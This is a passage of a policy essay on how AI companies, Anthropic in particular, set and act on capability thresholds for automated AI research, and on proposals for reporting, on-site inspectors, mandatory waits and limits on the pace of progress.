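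Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord arrived at an even lower figure, finding progress only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main reason it could publish. That may be true, but outsiders can't check METR's unpublished reasons as they can Ord's argument.

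Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already met the policy's threshold. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in a prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it reported in a technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that the company had met it.

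Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible. The technical document concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Anthropic said it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models.

Acting on a forecast was the right way to use an early-warning threshold, because waiting to observe the doubling would have taken longer. But 13 months had already passed since October 2025, when METR thinks the pace began to rise. If capability doubles every four months, it grows more than ninefold in 13 months. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because nobody can recognise a steeper trend until several models have followed it. But a company that needs 13 months to notice a change should set its threshold at about a tenth of the dangerous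 level.

### What the company did next

Crossing the line didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. By that point, the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development. At first it said only that it was evaluating the implications, according to Rodriguez. The analysis Sam McCandlish had promised was also meant to cover where the company stood against its policy and its new safety measures, ETV Bharat reports.

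thezvi had already called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. It does give the chief executive, the board and the Trust a chance to veto large advances in capability. Whether a line drawn in such a policy holds depends on how these people behave when holding it is expensive.

A company that stops development could fall well behind its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do AI research, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that holding back an earlier Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company much of its several-month lead.

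Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* critically describes two steps that Amodei announced on 30 November, which Anthropic would take alone. The company delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its security and its alignment work. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable models, though it may use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei asked Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

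Waits like these lengthen the development-cycle delay, which limits how fast gains can compound. With R = 1.2 and a one-month cycle, a lead takes at least 3.8 months to double in Burtsev's model. Adding 14 days to every cycle raises that minimum to about 5.5 months, adding 60 days raises it to about 11, and adding 90 days raises it to about 15. If a cycle lasts six months, an extra 14 days adds only 8 per cent to the doubling time. The rule therefore has the greatest effect on a company that has sped up the most, unless other work during the wait makes up for the lost time.

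Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that a pause took place, because outsiders didn't see the original start date and won't see the new one. The company also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. Meanwhile, it released new products on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The article does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

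The objection about verification is strong, but it doesn't show that the waits are useless. An outside evaluator with access to training records could check both dates, and Anthropic has committed to having such evaluators. An evaluator would find the exemption harder to police, because a better method for training a model to be honest, for example, may also make it a better research assistant.

### Reporting, inspectors and speed limits

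*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments take over some of this work. Its 22 authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They want governments to be able to see an intelligence explosion coming and slow it, but they don't name a level at which development should stop.

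Existing reporting laws either cover companies' internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Companies would disclose how they divide their research spending (which Cunningham and colleagues also ask for), how much AI contributes to the research, and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. They would also report incidents and explain how they decide whether to use a new model more widely inside the company. With these figures from Anthropic, an auditor could have tested the claim that it was below the line in August.

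The accuracy of a report depends on the honesty and competence of the company that writes it. The paper also suggests that outsiders evaluate models before companies use them internally, or that auditors work inside the companies. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one precedent. An inspector on site could shorten T in the safety margin, because nobody would have to wait for the next report. Inspectors help only if someone can act on what they find. Chan and colleagues also propose ways to pause particular research work in data centres.

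They also suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Without such a limit, progress could become so fast that a safe fixed line would be too low for any company to accept. Using existing estimates of the returns to research, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if there were no other bottlenecks. If capability doubled every four months at the start, it would then double every 12 days, and a company that took six months to react would have to stop at about one thirty-thousandth of the dangerous level.

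With a limit of one doubling every six months, the same company could draw its line at half the dangerous level, even if its research could go faster. The limit requires a reliable measure of capability, and a company could stay within it on the measured tasks while making much larger gains on others. The limit still seems more workable than a single stopping point. A company would continue only while it could show that the largest possible gain before its next decision would leave its AI below the lowest level that could plausibly be dangerous. If it couldn't measure well enough to show this, it would have to stop and improve its tests.

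Forethought would let companies set such limits for themselves. Each would work out how fast it could advance while its safety procedures kept up, and promise not to go faster. That pace would have to leave time for repeated tests, outside approval and whistleblowers, among other things. A company could break its promise if keeping it meant falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". This exception is understandable, but it could undo the limit. Two companies that each consider the other less cautious could both use it, and without inspectors neither could prove the other wrong.

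Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown divided those whose cooperation it would need. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it. The Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

There are serious reasons to oppose a slowdown, several of which Chan and colleagues concede. Faster AI progress could bring medical cures years or decades earlier, so a delay could lead to deaths that those cures would have prevented. AI might also speed up safety research. Governments could abuse the power to slow research, for example by slowing every company except one they favour. A superhuman system might change the world more slowly than people fear, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

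These arguments are more about how strict a limit should be than about whether companies should report their pace. Reporting does not delay cures, and it would help show whether a slowdown is needed. But published details could help other companies go faster, as McCandlish argued in defence of Anthropic's redactions. Confidential reports to a regulator or an auditor would reduce that risk, though the public would still have to trust someone else's account of the result.

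Competition is the hardest objection to answer. If one company stops alone, a less careful rival may overtake it, and the world would be no safer. A common limit avoids this only if everyone can verify that the others, including companies in other countries, are keeping to it. The methods for verifying this are still at an early stage. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them now, because research could soon move faster than governments normally make policy.
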